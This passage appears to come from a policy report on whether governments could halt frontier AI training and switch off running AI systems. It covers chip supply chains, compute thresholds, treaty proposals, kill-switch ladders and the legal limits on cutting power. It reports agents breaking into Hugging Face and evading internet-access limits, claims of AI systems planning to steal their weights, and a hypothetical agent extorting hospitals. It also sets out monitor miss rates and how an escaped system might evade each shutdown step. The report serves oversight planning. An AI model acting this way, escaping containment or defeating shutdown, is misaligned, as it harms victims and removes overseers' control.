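The scale is easy to estimate. Nvidia's H100 is the chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power, and it manages perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training. Over 90 days (7.8 million seconds) one H100 gets through about 3.1 × 10²¹. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations in that time would therefore need:

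10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000 chips

To stop such a run, a halt must keep anyone from using that many H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, for that long.

### Who makes the chips

A chip designer such as Nvidia sends its design to a factory, usually one owned by the Taiwanese company TSMC. The factory prints the circuits on silicon with lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the most advanced chips. It then mounts the finished processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Chipmakers call this last step advanced packaging.

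Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Its newest machines can cost up to $400 million each, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026). The research organisation Epoch AI finds that TSMC has most of the world's capacity to make the most advanced processors and controls essentially all of the packaging that leading AI chips use. Three companies make the memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

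The stage at which a government halted chip production would affect who else was hurt. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory, by value, but only about 12% of its advanced processor output. Stopping the packaging lines would therefore affect little besides AI chips, while closing the advanced factories would also stop the other 88% of their output, which goes into products such as phones and laptops.

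Memory may be the first of these control points to weaken. In the second quarter of 2026, China's CXMT had 7% of the world market for DRAM, the class of memory that includes the high-bandwidth kind. Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) reports that this was nearly double its share a year earlier. By the third quarter it was 9%, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). These figures cover all DRAM, so they are weak evidence about high-bandwidth memory, and Counterpoint Research, which produced them, thinks CXMT's share could fall as Korean firms start supplying a new generation of high-bandwidth memory. But Counterpoint is also watching how much CXMT will spend on making that memory. If CXMT succeeds, a halt on memory would need Beijing's agreement as well as Seoul's and Washington's.

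A halt at any of these stages would take effect slowly. If ASML stopped shipping machines, chipmakers would keep using the ones they have, and if TSMC stopped making chips, every chip already sold would keep running. A halt meant to take effect within days has to cover the chips that are already installed.

### Who owns the chips, and where they are

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total.

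In the leakage formula, s, the share of the activity that passes through control points, is 71%. If all five companies obeyed an order and nobody else did, 29% of the computing power would keep running. That is 5.8 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 180 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ calculations each, and a single run might be enough to cause the harm.

Such an order would also stop a lot of work besides training. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading developers' models. Google and Meta, for example, use large amounts of it to choose which posts and advertisements people see. A government that wanted to spare those uses would need a way to tell training from other work.

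A halt could reach OpenAI and Anthropic more easily than the ownership figures suggest, because they rent nearly all their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. These suppliers resemble Kraakman's bouncers, since they could cut a developer off without its consent. Google is a harder case because it also trains its own models and would have to halt its own business.

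The largest AI data centers are easy to notice. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle first in November, with 1,037 megawatts (MW) for its computing equipment. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had 946 MW, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. About 80% of these data center estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

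The 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. A government could post an inspector at each within days if they were all on its territory. The remaining 56% is in smaller or less visible places.

| Control point | Who controls it | What keeps running if it stops | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML alone | Existing machines and all existing chips | Sastry and colleagues |
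| Advanced packaging | TSMC, almost alone | All chips already packaged | Epoch AI |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three companies | All chips already made | Epoch AI |
| Ownership of chips | Five companies hold 71% | The other 29% | Epoch AI |
| Large data centres | 86 sites hold about 44% | The other 56% | Epoch AI |

### Four properties of computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for governing AI through chips. Its 19 contributors included staff of OpenAI and several universities. It argues that compute is detectable, excludable (an owner or seller can keep people from using it) and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is concentrated. The paper rates compute high on all four counts, and algorithms low on detectability and excludability.

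Data centres used for frontier training are certainly detectable. Epoch AI finds the sites it tracks with satellite images and building permits, and a government could also use electricity bills and customs records. Epoch has projected that the largest training run could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years, too many for anyone to hide. Smaller runs are harder to see. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and Epoch estimates that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips, so the 32,000 chips in the example would need about 45 MW. Epoch generally includes American sites only if their computing equipment will eventually draw about 100 MW.

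Whether people can be denied the use of AI chips depends on who has the chips. A manufacturer can refuse to sell a chip, and a cloud company can close a customer's account. Once a chip is in its user's own building, somebody has to go there to stop its use, unless the chip contains a mechanism that lets outsiders restrict it. Sastry and colleagues discuss such mechanisms as a possibility but caution that some of their proposals still need fundamental research.

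Inspectors can count chips, and engineers know how fast each type runs. But the H100-equivalent is a rough unit because it compares chips on one kind of calculation, and Epoch warns that real performance differs. The number of calculations used to train a model is harder to establish. Developers often keep it secret, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had fully standardised how to count it.

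The supply of AI chips has stayed concentrated since 2024, except in chip design. Sastry and colleagues reported that Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. Google now has a quarter of the world's AI computing power, and chips it designed itself make up the largest share of that. A halt that relied on Nvidia alone would miss Google's chips, although they need the same kinds of packaging and memory as Nvidia's.

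### Plans for a halt

The most detailed plans come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list 35 tools that a halt might use and grade how ready each one is. High means that no technological hurdle remains, medium means that using the tool would take significant effort, and low means that no working prototype exists.

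| Readiness | Tools | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | 15 | Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, shutting chip factories in a way rivals can check |
| Medium | 12 | Moving chips into declared data centres, restricting chipmaking equipment, protecting model weights from theft |
| Low | 8 | Chips that report their own location, chips that limit what they run, monitoring of personal computers |

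The grades are the researchers' preliminary estimates and cover only technology. Espionage rates high, for instance, although any government would find it hard to spy on every rival's data centres. But the grades suggest that a government could carry out a crude halt with existing methods. Most of the missing tools are for stopping dangerous training from a distance while letting harmless work continue.

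Barnett and colleagues sketch two plans. In "Last-minute Wake-up", governments act only after AI has done serious harm. They deal with the immediate emergency, then monitor computing worldwide, either switching chips off or allowing work that inspectors can verify. In the "Chip Production Moratorium", governments halt production of new AI chips. These chips are made in a few dozen advanced factories, which are so big and use so much power that rival states could easily confirm they had closed.

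A moratorium on production would limit the growth of AI computing power, but it would not stop a training run already under way. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that AI computing power will increase tenfold in two years. If production stopped today, the world would have about a tenth as much by then as it otherwise would.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, proposes a treaty that covers existing chips as well. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a hundredth of the size of the run in the example. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Governments would have to find existing chips and bring them into monitored data centres. Outside those centres, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of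 16 H100s together.

Sixteen H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10²² calculations and about five years to reach 10²⁴, so an owner who stayed within the limit could do some unapproved training but nothing near the banned size. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit is well above what a household would own.

The ban would also cover training runs as large as some that developers have already completed. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations for training DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both open-weight models. People could keep using these models but could not train new ones at that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

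They think a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries, without worldwide enforcement, might gain a couple of years. Chinese developers have less computing power, but they have enough for a large run. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. If Colossus 2 has the 1.4 million H100-equivalents that Epoch projected for it, Horinger has nearly 100,000 and could complete a run of 10²⁶ calculations in about a month.

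The treaty is too slow to serve as an emergency halt on its own, because governments would have to negotiate it, find millions of chips and train inspectors. Scher and colleagues say the political will for this doesn't exist, so they propose to proceed in stages. They also accept the risk that a country could abandon the treaty and start training quickly, because the chips would still exist. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but everyone would lose the AI services that already exist.

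### Pauses in 2026

Two developers paused some of their own training in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then suspended part of its reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

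OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in one of its training runs got past limits on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, as well as testing them and running them with tools. The August pauses had ended within weeks, but OpenAI set no end date for this one and said it would resume when it was confident that it had added enough safeguards.

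A developer can evidently stop its own training quickly, since it controls the account under which the chips run. In each of these pauses, the company decided for itself and no rule required its competitors to stop, so none was an industry-wide halt. The pauses also had a narrower purpose than such a halt would. OpenAI wanted to fix its safeguards and carry on, so it could accept a few weeks' delay without knowing what anyone else would do.

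Governments can also slow the building of data centres. Texas paused grid approvals for them in August 2026, with some exemptions. Such a pause affects sites still waiting for power but not capacity already operating, such as the 824 MW at Abilene, and developers can look for sites in other states. Even without exemptions, it could delay future training runs but not interrupt a current one.

A halt that interrupts a training run might only postpone it. Developers save copies of the weights at many points during training, so they can usually resume from the last copy when the halt ends. A two-week halt on a 90-day run would delay the model by about two weeks.

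### Untracked chips and scattered training

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, identifies 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He judges five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible.

One way a halt could fail is if chips spread to places where nobody can find them. Smuggled chips lack the sales records that would help investigators locate them, and Epoch's figures for China exclude them. States might also stockpile chips before a ban, or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Most AI chips are still in a fairly small number of large sites, but the number elsewhere matters more than the share, because a developer needs only enough chips for one training run. Owners can also move chips out of a country that bans their use, as happened with cryptocurrency mining machines in China in 2021.

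Another route is distributed training, in which a developer spreads one run over many sites. Training normally requires chips to exchange data constantly over very fast links, so developers put them close together. Researchers at leading companies and in smaller groups keep publishing ways to reduce that traffic. If these methods become good enough, clusters that are each too small to need monitoring could train a large model together.

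The treaty's limit would make this expensive for the largest runs. Matching the 32,000 chips in the example would take about 2,000 clusters of 16 chips and cost about $1 billion in 2025 prices, and the slower links would add to that. A run at the treaty's threshold of 10²⁴ needs only a hundredth as many clusters. Barnett suggests that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the permitted size, or ask internet providers and intelligence agencies to look for signs of such runs. Each of these measures would bring more people under surveillance.

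### Better algorithms

Barnett puts algorithmic progress among the changes that are almost impossible to reverse. He cites estimates that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, matching the result of the run of 10²⁶ calculations a year later would take between about 1.7 × 10²⁴ and 3.3 × 10²⁵ calculations.

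| Yearly reduction | Chips needed now | Chips needed after two years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 32,000 | 3,600 | About 7 |
| 60 times | 32,000 | 9 | Just under 2 |

At the slower rate, governments would have several years before a cluster that the treaty does not cover could train a model this capable. At the faster rate, a group could train one two years from now on equipment costing perhaps $300,000.

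Scher and colleagues take their figure of 3 from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues. The estimates differ partly because researchers define the same level of ability differently. Those who measure how well a model predicts text tend to find slower progress than those who use scores on exams and practical tasks. Developers have learned to raise those scores with extra training at the end, which adds little to the total calculation. Estimates also depend on whose progress a study follows. A company that catches up with a rival can copy methods that already work, and may train its model on the rival's outputs. Its own run then seems to need very little calculation, because the total leaves out the calculations that produced those outputs.

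Missing data widens the range further, because few developers publish their training totals and researchers have to estimate the rest. If the true improvement over a year is threefold and a researcher underestimates the newer model's training total by a factor of three, the improvement will appear to be ninefold.

None of these figures is a forecast of progress under a halt. Researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, and a halt that took away their chips would probably slow them. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the calculations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, which equals nearly two years' progress at the slower rate.

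The disagreement hardly matters for a short halt. After one month, the example run would need about 29,000 chips at the slower rate or 23,000 at the faster one, and a government could look for either number in the same places. But after five years, even at the slower rate, a ban with an initial threshold of 10²⁴ calculations would have to lower it to about 4 × 10²¹ to block equally capable models, and a single H100 could perform that many calculations in four months.

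This is why the treaty also restricts research into better algorithms, though Scher and colleagues concede that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. They think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field, and that governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. That is still a far larger group than the makers of chips. Barnett adds that the plan would largely fail if AI systems could do the research themselves. Governments also cannot withdraw a method that researchers have already published, just as the film studios could not withdraw DeCSS.

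### The case against compute thresholds

The simplest objection to a threshold is that the number of calculations used in training is a poor measure of danger. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a specialised model, such as one for military use, could pose major risks after relatively little training, but they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone because controls on it would intrude on too many people. A threshold therefore needs other laws beside it, since it mainly addresses the risks from the most capable general models and does little about a small model that helps design a weapon.

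Models can also improve after training. Some now get better results by working on a problem for longer, and a limit on training calculations doesn't cover the extra computation. Barnett replies that if reaching a dangerous level this way takes a great many chips, the work would have to happen on large clusters that governments would already be monitoring. His argument doesn't hold if a few chips are enough.

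Rules based on what a model can do, which critics might prefer, would take effect later because tests can start only once a model exists. By the time a government has the results, someone may already have copied the weights. Barnett and colleagues also rate compute thresholds as technically ready and ability thresholds as needing significant work. The number of calculations used in training is therefore more useful for deciding which runs to stop in an emergency than for deciding which finished models are dangerous.

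The strongest objection is that the treaty would burden people who pose no danger. A ban starting at 10²⁴ calculations would stop many training runs that would have produced something useful and harmless, and tracking chips and researchers would give governments new powers that they could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept this risk, but reply that if a company built superintelligence, between one and ten people could end up controlling the most powerful technology in the world. Their case rests on the belief that superintelligence may come soon and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Readers who share these beliefs may consider the surveillance and lost benefits a modest sacrifice, but those who think the danger is remote would be accepting them for very little.

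## Could AI systems that are already running be switched off?

A halt on training would leave finished models running. A dangerous system could run in many more places than it could be trained in, and most of them are smaller and harder to detect. A 200-gigabyte model would fit in the memory of three H100 chips, whereas the example training run needed 32,000.

To stop a running AI system, someone has to act on the model, the machines that run it, or the network and electricity those machines need. Different parties control these.

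### Who holds each switch

Refineries and chemical plants already have emergency shutdown systems that stop a process when conditions become hazardous. *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in November 2026, considers how the idea could apply to AI. It sorts possible shutdowns into levels, from chips and buildings up to the software and communications that let an AI system act online. Each level has an "intervention owner", the party technically able to carry out a shutdown there, which may not be the developer. Shutdowns at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, a data-centre operator could disconnect one chip or the whole building.

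*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026), by political scientist Jeff Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, arranges similar options as a ladder of six steps, the last of which is the most costly and least precise. The paper covers only US authority. It deals with loss of control, meaning that people can no longer adequately restrain a general-purpose AI system that acts on its own.

| Step | Who can act | Why it might fail |
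|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer, or the company using the model | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect the system and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
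| 5. Force a network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, the building's operator | Many private parties must act, and legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut grid electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

Every later step depends on somebody noticing the problem. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI uses an AI monitor to check the reasoning that its agents write out as they work. If staff can't identify an alarm as false within 30 minutes, they must pause the activity. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company that designs a monitor after an incident knows what to look for.

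Anthropic reported that in ten trials on 40 simulated attacks, its monitors caught eight of the attacks every time, missed 20 every time, and caught the other 12 only sometimes. The research nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

Once somebody notices a problem, the narrow switches can work quickly. Agent Kill Switch, a product from the Salesforce-owned company MuleSoft, lets an operator stop a single request, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. It also blocks the passwords, digital keys and other credentials that the agent needs for its work. MuleSoft claims that the shutdown works even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios cites no independent test.

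The data-centre operator has a blunter and more complete way to shut down servers, because it can turn them off whether they are running on grid power or on the building's own generators. But many operators run colocation data centres, where they supply only space, power and cooling for other companies' machines and may not know what any of them is running.

If the operator refuses, officials could try to disconnect the building from the network. They would have to get every carrier that serves it to cut its connections, and one missed connection would keep the system online. Cutting grid power looks easier because a building usually has only one electricity utility, but Colgan and colleagues consider this "at best a weak backstop".

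### One company's service, or copies on many machines

A chatbot that runs only on its developer's account is about as close as AI gets to air traffic control. It runs on many servers, so Axios is right that it has no single plug, but one company sends instructions to all those servers.

The company also has to be willing to switch its system off. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, argues that it is hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams. It adds that when developers saw AI systems planning to steal their own weights, they found reasons to dismiss each incident. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 are some evidence that companies can be willing to stop, although a company loses less money immediately by pausing a training run than by switching off a service that customers pay for.

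A developer can also sign away its ability to switch off a model. Colgan and colleagues imagine a developer that licenses a closed model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines in a colocation data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the running agent. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments from them. The developer can't stop it, even though the model is closed and runs in an identifiable place, and the firm sees no reason to because its own monitoring shows nothing wrong.

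If many operators run copies of an AI system and one copy is enough to cause the harm, a shutdown works only if every operator complies. If each of 30 operators independently has a 95% chance of complying within a day, the chance that all of them do is about 21%.

Colgan and colleagues exclude the hardest case from their analysis. They write that cutting the power is unlikely to work if a system can set itself up on other machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

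### Why officials could not lawfully cut the power quickly

Colgan and colleagues argue, mainly on legal grounds, that if the United States decided tomorrow to stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity, neither federal nor state officials could legally do so quickly. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the rules for the grid make no provision for disconnecting an industrial site at short notice in such an emergency, and do not allow for the possibility that computing in one building could endanger people thousands of miles away.

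If private firms won't act, officials' most realistic option is to seek a court order. They might eventually get one, but the system could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime.

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways a shutdown order could fail, including difficulty finding where the AI system is physically running, backup power on the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. They also argue that the shutdown laws proposed so far focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

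The federal government has emergency powers over electricity, but it has mostly used them to keep power flowing. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration used powers meant for war and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department also used emergency powers to tell data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators, so that homes could have more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

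The department issued a similar order on 12 October, according to The National's *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (2026). It let PJM, which operates the grid in 13 states from New Jersey to Kentucky, direct data centres and other large customers to switch to backup generation if necessary. The order lasted until 16 October.

Officials have a recently used procedure for taking data centres off the grid, but it keeps the computers running. Grid operators can also order utilities to cut customers off as a last resort when electricity runs short. The equipment for rapid disconnection evidently exists, but Colgan and colleagues find no authority to disconnect a customer over what its computers are doing.

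Legal doubt does not always stop a government, as Roosevelt's closure of the banks showed. Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. Their argument is about a moderately dangerous system, like the one in their example, where the evidence is disputed and the harm is still limited. A utility phoned by an official in such a case would probably want to know who would pay if the official was wrong, and might well wait for a judge.

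### What happened when data centres lost the grid

Data centres have batteries and generators because their customers expect them to keep running through power cuts. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, has had at least three such events since 2024.

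| Date | Cause | What the data centres did |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | A high-voltage line failed | About 70 left the grid at once |
| February 2025 | A high-voltage line malfunctioned | About 40 switched to backup power at once |
| Summer 2025 | Fire at a substation in Loudoun County | Those it served used backup power for several days |

The details of the first two episodes come from a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in alchristie's *The Tail Wagging the Dog*. Those data centres disconnected automatically, without anyone ordering them to. Their equipment detects disturbances on the grid and switches to backup supplies until the power is stable again. The 40 data centres in the 2025 episode had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes.

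The Loudoun fire is the closest parallel to a deliberate power cut, because the substation could not supply its customers regardless of what their equipment did. *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, by bobgottlieb, cites Virginia's environmental regulator as the source for the use of backup power over several days in late June and early July. Generators stop when their fuel runs out, so a power cut could eventually work if officials also stopped fuel deliveries. But several days is far longer than the FAA took to clear the sky, and stopping deliveries would presumably need another order with its own legal basis.

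The Energy Department said in October 2026 that the country also had 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation. That is more than twenty times the 1.5 gigawatts that bobgottlieb gives for the July 2024 episode, although the department's figure may include generators at other kinds of site.

Sudden disconnection can endanger the grid, because power plants have to produce as much electricity as customers use, and too much supply can make plants fail just as too little can. In both Virginia line failures, PJM had to reduce supply quickly after losing less than 2,000 megawatts of demand. Mike Bryson, PJM's senior vice president of operations, said this caused concern but no emergency, and asked what would happen at 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts.

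The computing equipment at Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site alone amounts to about two-thirds of the load lost in July 2024. A planned cut would be safer than an accident because the grid operator could prepare for it. But preparation takes time, and officials who needed to stop a system within minutes might have to choose between disrupting the grid and leaving the system running for longer.

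### What else would stop

Broader shutdowns cause more collateral damage. Revoking one agent's credentials affects whoever was using that agent. Closing a colocation data centre stops every tenant's machines, including those of tenants that may have nothing to do with AI. In October 2025 a fault in Amazon's cloud region in northern Virginia (a group of data centres serving one area) disrupted banks, messaging apps and games in several countries for much of a day. Engineers were trying to restore the service throughout, whereas a shutdown order would keep it off.

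Cutting power to a whole area to shut down one building would cost even more. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that a blackout would have to affect around 100 million people for about a week to cause $100 billion of damage, or roughly $140 per person per day. At that rate, disconnecting a substation that also served 50,000 people would cost about $21 million over three days. The rate is probably too high for a local blackout, because neighbouring areas can help, and too low if the substation serves a hospital whose generator fails.

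Governments have accepted severe disruption in earlier halts. The 2001 grounding stopped airline flights for two days and stranded more than 33,000 passengers in Canada, and the 1933 bank closure stopped ordinary banking for a week. Closing one data centre for a few days would be modest by comparison, and even closing a cloud region might be tolerable if the danger were as plain as it was on 11 September.

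The AI case is harder for two reasons. First, the 1933 order added less disruption than its scope suggests, because most banks were already closed or limiting withdrawals. The services in a cloud region, by contrast, would be working normally until the order. Second, the Command Center could exempt medical flights one at a time in 2001, but a utility that cuts power to a building cannot spare the hospital records stored on a server inside. Narrow switches allow such exemptions, which is a good reason to try them first.

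The cost of a shutdown also depends on how officials determine that it can end. In 1933, bank examiners could judge, at least roughly, which banks were sound enough to reopen. Officials who had closed a data centre would need a way to show that the AI system was gone before they let the machines restart, and each day of checking would cost innocent tenants more.

### Shutting down the internet

RAND, an American research organisation, has examined measures that go far beyond the six steps. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a preliminary study, considers an AI system that has spread across the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. It covers three responses that one country could in principle carry out quickly and alone: a global internet shutdown, a nuclear explosion high above the Earth whose electromagnetic pulse would damage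 electronics, and a specialised "tool" AI deployed against the rogue one.

Vermeer found no reliable option for shutting down a rogue AI, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025). Each option is highly uncertain, faces prohibitive practical barriers and would do catastrophic collateral damage. According to a summary of the study by the news site 112.ua, the internet might be practically impossible to disconnect because it has so many cables and so much built-in redundancy, and the rogue system might turn a tool AI to its own advantage.

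The internet can be redundant even though its undersea cables form the narrow points that Farrell and Newman describe. A country whose undersea cables all failed would still have working networks at home, and an AI system running there could keep operating. Shutting down the internet would also disrupt much of the communication officials need to coordinate their response. Canada and the United States could close their airspace together in 2001 because their telephones still worked.

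### Are narrow shutdowns enough?

Much of the work on kill switches is based on the assumption that several narrow shutdowns, each backing up the one before, will deal with most incidents. This is persuasive for ordinary misuse. Feldgoise and colleagues note that if a criminal is using a commercial model, the provider can block the person's internet address or restrict access to the model without other customers noticing.

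Arithmetic also supports the assumption if the layers fail independently. If each of the five steps after detection fails one time in ten, all five will fail together only once in 100,000 cases. But if even one case in a hundred has a common cause that defeats every step, such as nobody realising that anything is wrong, the overall failure rate is about one in a hundred, a thousand times higher. Colgan and colleagues think common causes are likely, because a capable system could deceive or pressure the people who would order the shutdown.

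Narrow shutdowns also depend on somebody knowing where the system is. Feldgoise and colleagues write that before giving an order, officials must work out where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to contact them, and how to verify that it worked. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping it may take both broader shutdowns and more coordination.

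The Hugging Face incident shows how long it can take to find the first of these answers. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI had developed and operated the agents and had records of what they did. A government agency starting from a victim's complaint would have had much less information.

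Barnett and colleagues think controls inside a data centre, such as switches that disable its chips, are ready to use now, but that working out which data centres need monitoring would take significant effort. Inference makes that harder, because a server running a dangerous model may look like any other AI server in the building, judging by its size and power use.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed that AI chips run only with a valid licence. An authority could then stop a system by withholding authorisation, without having to find the hardware or send anyone to the building. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but would need hardening against sophisticated tampering, and that countries with access to cutting-edge chips would have to coordinate to include it in all of them. Chips sold before the requirement took effect would keep working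 without a licence.

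## What could a halt do about model weights that are already public?

Chips without a licence check matter most for open-weight models, which no developer can switch off for everyone. To stop such a model, a government would have to find everyone who had downloaded it.

### Thirteen chips or ten thousand

Barnett estimates that a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, and that a cluster of only a few can then run it. The weights of the top open models come to about 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding those weights takes:

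1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5, or 13 chips

Training needs roughly 800 to 8,000 times as many chips as running one copy. Thirteen chips is the minimum for running a copy, since they also need memory for the text the model is working on.

The largest open models already exceed that figure. In November 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, about 2.8 trillion of them, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. At two bytes each, they take up 5.6 terabytes and need 70 chips. But engineers can round each weight to half a byte, which loses some accuracy and shrinks the file to 1.4 terabytes. That fits on 18 chips, which would cost about $560,000 at 2025 prices. Few individuals could afford this, but a medium-sized company or a successful criminal group could. Downloading the smaller file over a gigabit connection takes just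 over three hours.

A 1-terabyte model fits in the memory of 16 H100s, the most the MIRI treaty allows without monitoring. The compressed K3.1 Pro is slightly too large, but an owner could still run it more slowly by keeping part of the weights in ordinary computer memory.

Serving millions of people could take thousands of chips. In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it had served all its users over one day with an average of about 1,800 chips. Its models wrote 168 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, or about 93 million per chip. At that rate, giving 10 million people 10,000 tokens each a day, or about 7,500 words, would take about 1,100 chips. K3.1 Pro would need perhaps three times as many, because it uses about 104 billion of its weights for each token, compared with 37 billion in DeepSeek's models at the time.

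| Task | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | 10,000–100,000 |
| Serving K3.1 Pro to 10 million people who chat with it | 3,000 |
| Running one compressed copy of K3.1 Pro | 18 |
| Running one copy of a 1-terabyte model | 13 |

These 3,000 chips would cover only conversation. An agent that works for hours can use a hundred times as many tokens as a person chatting, so 10 million people using agents might need 300,000 chips. A halt could therefore stop most large-scale use of an open model by closing big data centres, but it would miss small groups running their own copies. Owners outside the top five hold 5.8 million H100-equivalents, which could in principle run more than 300,000 copies of K3.1 Pro.

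### Who makes the best open models

Moonshot posted K3.1 Pro's weights on Hugging Face so that others could run the model themselves, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. A month later it was still the highest-scoring open model. Moonshot's main Chinese rivals are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* notes that Chinese developers led the field for most of 2026.

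Companies in other countries have released open models too. The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in the same week as Moonshot, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Nvidia and the start-up Reflection published models for businesses, and Amazon released Ergo, the best American open model, on 1 December.

People use open-weight models heavily. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) counts traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. In August 2026, eight of the ten busiest models there had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. The count leaves out people who use closed models through the developers' own apps.

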